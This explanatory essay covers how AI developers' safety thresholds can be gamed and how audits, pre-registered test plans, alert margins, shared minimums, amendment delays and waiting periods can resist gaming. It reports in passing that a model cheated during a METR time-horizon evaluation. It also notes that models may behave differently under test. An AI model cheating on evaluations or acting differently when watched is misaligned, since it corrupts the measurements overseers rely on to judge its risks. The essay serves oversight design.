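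A company that voluntarily invites an auditor can choose a lenient one or decline to invite a strict one back. Suppose an auditor earns 100 per audit, and reporting a crossed threshold brings a 30% chance of losing the client's next ten audits. An honest report of a crossed threshold then costs the auditor an expected 300. Auditors would no longer face this loss if a regulator assigned them in rotation and paid them from a levy on all developers. The regulator would still have to find enough people with the right skills, and developers would have to trust auditors they didn't choose with valuable secrets.

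A reviewer's access to information matters as well as its independence. METR had unpublished material when it found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Germany's bank supervisors were independent but did not see the interest rates that pointed to understated risk.

AI developers commit to little internal checking in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The scores are based on what companies have written down, so some companies may do more in practice.

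### Fixing the test before seeing the result

A scorer who controls the test can often get a different result without falsifying anything. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated, and its measured time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating.

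Both ways of counting cheating are defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count a failure. But it has found a way around its instructions, and a safety test shouldn't reward that with a lower score. If the threshold were 100 hours, the choice would determine whether the model crossed it. A developer that chose after seeing both figures could pick the convenient one and defend the choice with a reasonable argument.

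A threshold rule is also harder to game if it includes a stopping rule, which fixes the number of test runs in advance and requires the developer to report all of them. Without a stopping rule, a developer can run the test several times and report only the lowest score. If a model is exactly at the threshold, so that each noisy test has an even chance of putting it below, the lowest of four scores has a 94% chance of being below the threshold. Even an honest developer can bias the result downward by repeating only the tests that gave surprisingly high scores.

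The plan should also specify the elicitation effort, including how many hours the testers will spend and which tools the model will have. Leaving out good tools, such as the experimental scaffold that helped Claude Opus 4.6, can make a capable model look safe. A model may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, and no testing plan fully solves this.

Fixed plans go out of date quickly, because new models soon saturate the tests. A developer could instead write a new plan for each model, file it with an outsider before testing starts, and explain any later change. Björkegren and colleagues similarly registered their experiment in advance, and the 2026 appendix describes how they departed from the plan. There is no direct evidence yet of how much this approach would reduce gaming by AI developers, but its main drawbacks are some paperwork and lost flexibility.

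### Alerts before the threshold

A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which give an early warning that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. Stelling and colleagues also call for safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

The margin between the alert and the threshold should cover the expected rise in scores between tests plus the amount by which a test can understate ability. If scores rise by 3 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and a test can understate ability by 4 points, the alert should be at least 3 × 3 + 4 = 13 points below the threshold. With tests every six months, it should be at least 22 points below. A developer can use a smaller margin if it tests more often.

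A margin requires a threshold with a number. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue for quantitative thresholds partly so that people can tell when they are getting close. Most of the company thresholds they list give no numbers, but one from the developer Magic applies when a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws. A developer could notice a twofold or fivefold reduction in cost and prepare before it reaches tenfold. It would be harder to tell how far a model is from "severe" harm.

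The alert is also a threshold, so people can game it. They will have little reason to if it triggers only a light response, such as more thorough tests. An alert that triggered the full safeguards would just be a stricter threshold. Precautionary classification guards against weak testing better than an alert does, but it also burdens a larger number of harmless models.

### A minimum for every developer

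A company that writes its own threshold can loosen it when rivals are less strict. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, though each developer could still set a stricter rule for itself. This would make it harder to rewrite a threshold or choose a convenient measuring model, because no single company would control either.

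A comparison of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies on cybersecurity found that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. The version of Anthropic's policy in the comparison had no cybersecurity threshold.

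Anterola and colleagues convert these descriptions into expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm from each success. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The researchers then adjust the added harm for how the developer releases the model. If restricting access to trusted customers cuts it by 80%, it falls to $40 million.

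This makes disagreements easier to locate, but it also creates more numbers to game. If an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and each has an 80% chance, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. Lowering each estimate to 70%, which might look like reasonable caution, reduces the result to 17%. An interested party that supplies such estimates can skew them, as has happened with banks' risk models.

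The baseline for measuring an increase in harm is also uncertain. One estimate puts worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A 1% increase is $5 billion on the first figure and $166 million on the second, so only the first would meet a $1 billion minimum. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any minimum yet.

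They are more confident about automated AI research, where they would establish the normal pace of progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They say this would cover all three companies' thresholds. Any common minimum still needs a body that can audit it and impose consequences, and no such body exists for all developers. The minimum might also become a target if companies with stricter rules saw no reason to stay above it.

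### New kinds of case and changes to the rule

No list of thresholds will cover every danger, so a rule needs a catch-all that lets someone respond to a serious case outside its criteria. The European Commission has one for AI models below its compute threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' own frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

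A catch-all is also an exception route, and transplant hospitals used theirs heavily because it moved their own patients up. A catch-all for AI should be safer if it can only add safeguards, because the developer then has no reason to overuse it. But the developer may never use it, so an outsider should be able to invoke it too. This discretion also makes the rule less predictable, and an official could abuse it to hold back a company for political reasons.

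The most powerful way to game a threshold is to rewrite it as a case approaches it, and rules for amending the threshold can block this. A developer could promise that any loosening will take effect only after six months and will not apply to models already in training. Tightening could take effect at once. The developer would then have to loosen the rule before it knew which models would benefit. A fixed date for the next review would also help, since nobody could suspect the developer of choosing the moment.

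Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate revision from a weakened commitment. Anthropic's log made the removal of its lower research threshold visible but did not prevent it. A six-month delay on rule changes would have prevented it, but would also keep a bad rule in force for that long. A company could repeal a voluntary promise of delay, so the commitment would be more convincing in a law or a contract.

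### Waiting periods

A rule can also require a fixed wait instead of depending on a score. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait applies to every such model, whatever its test results, so the company can't avoid it by testing weakly or interpreting a capability threshold generously. The wait is useful if staff or outside evaluators spend the time looking for problems.

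Under a fixed waiting period, the developer can still decide what counts as a new frontier model. It might describe a large improvement as an update to an existing model, or save several improvements for one release and wait only once. The waiting period also needs a clear starting point, because "finished training" could refer to several different dates. Since the wait is the same for every model, it delays harmless models unnecessarily and may be far too short for dangerous ones.

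A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If a company produces a new model every 70 days, a 14-day wait takes up a fifth of the cycle. If automated research cut the cycle to 28 days, the same wait would take up half. The pressure to shorten the wait would also grow, and it is too early to know whether Anthropic would resist. But for outsiders with access to the company's computing records, checking whether it had waited 14 days would be much easier than checking whether AI had doubled the pace of its research.
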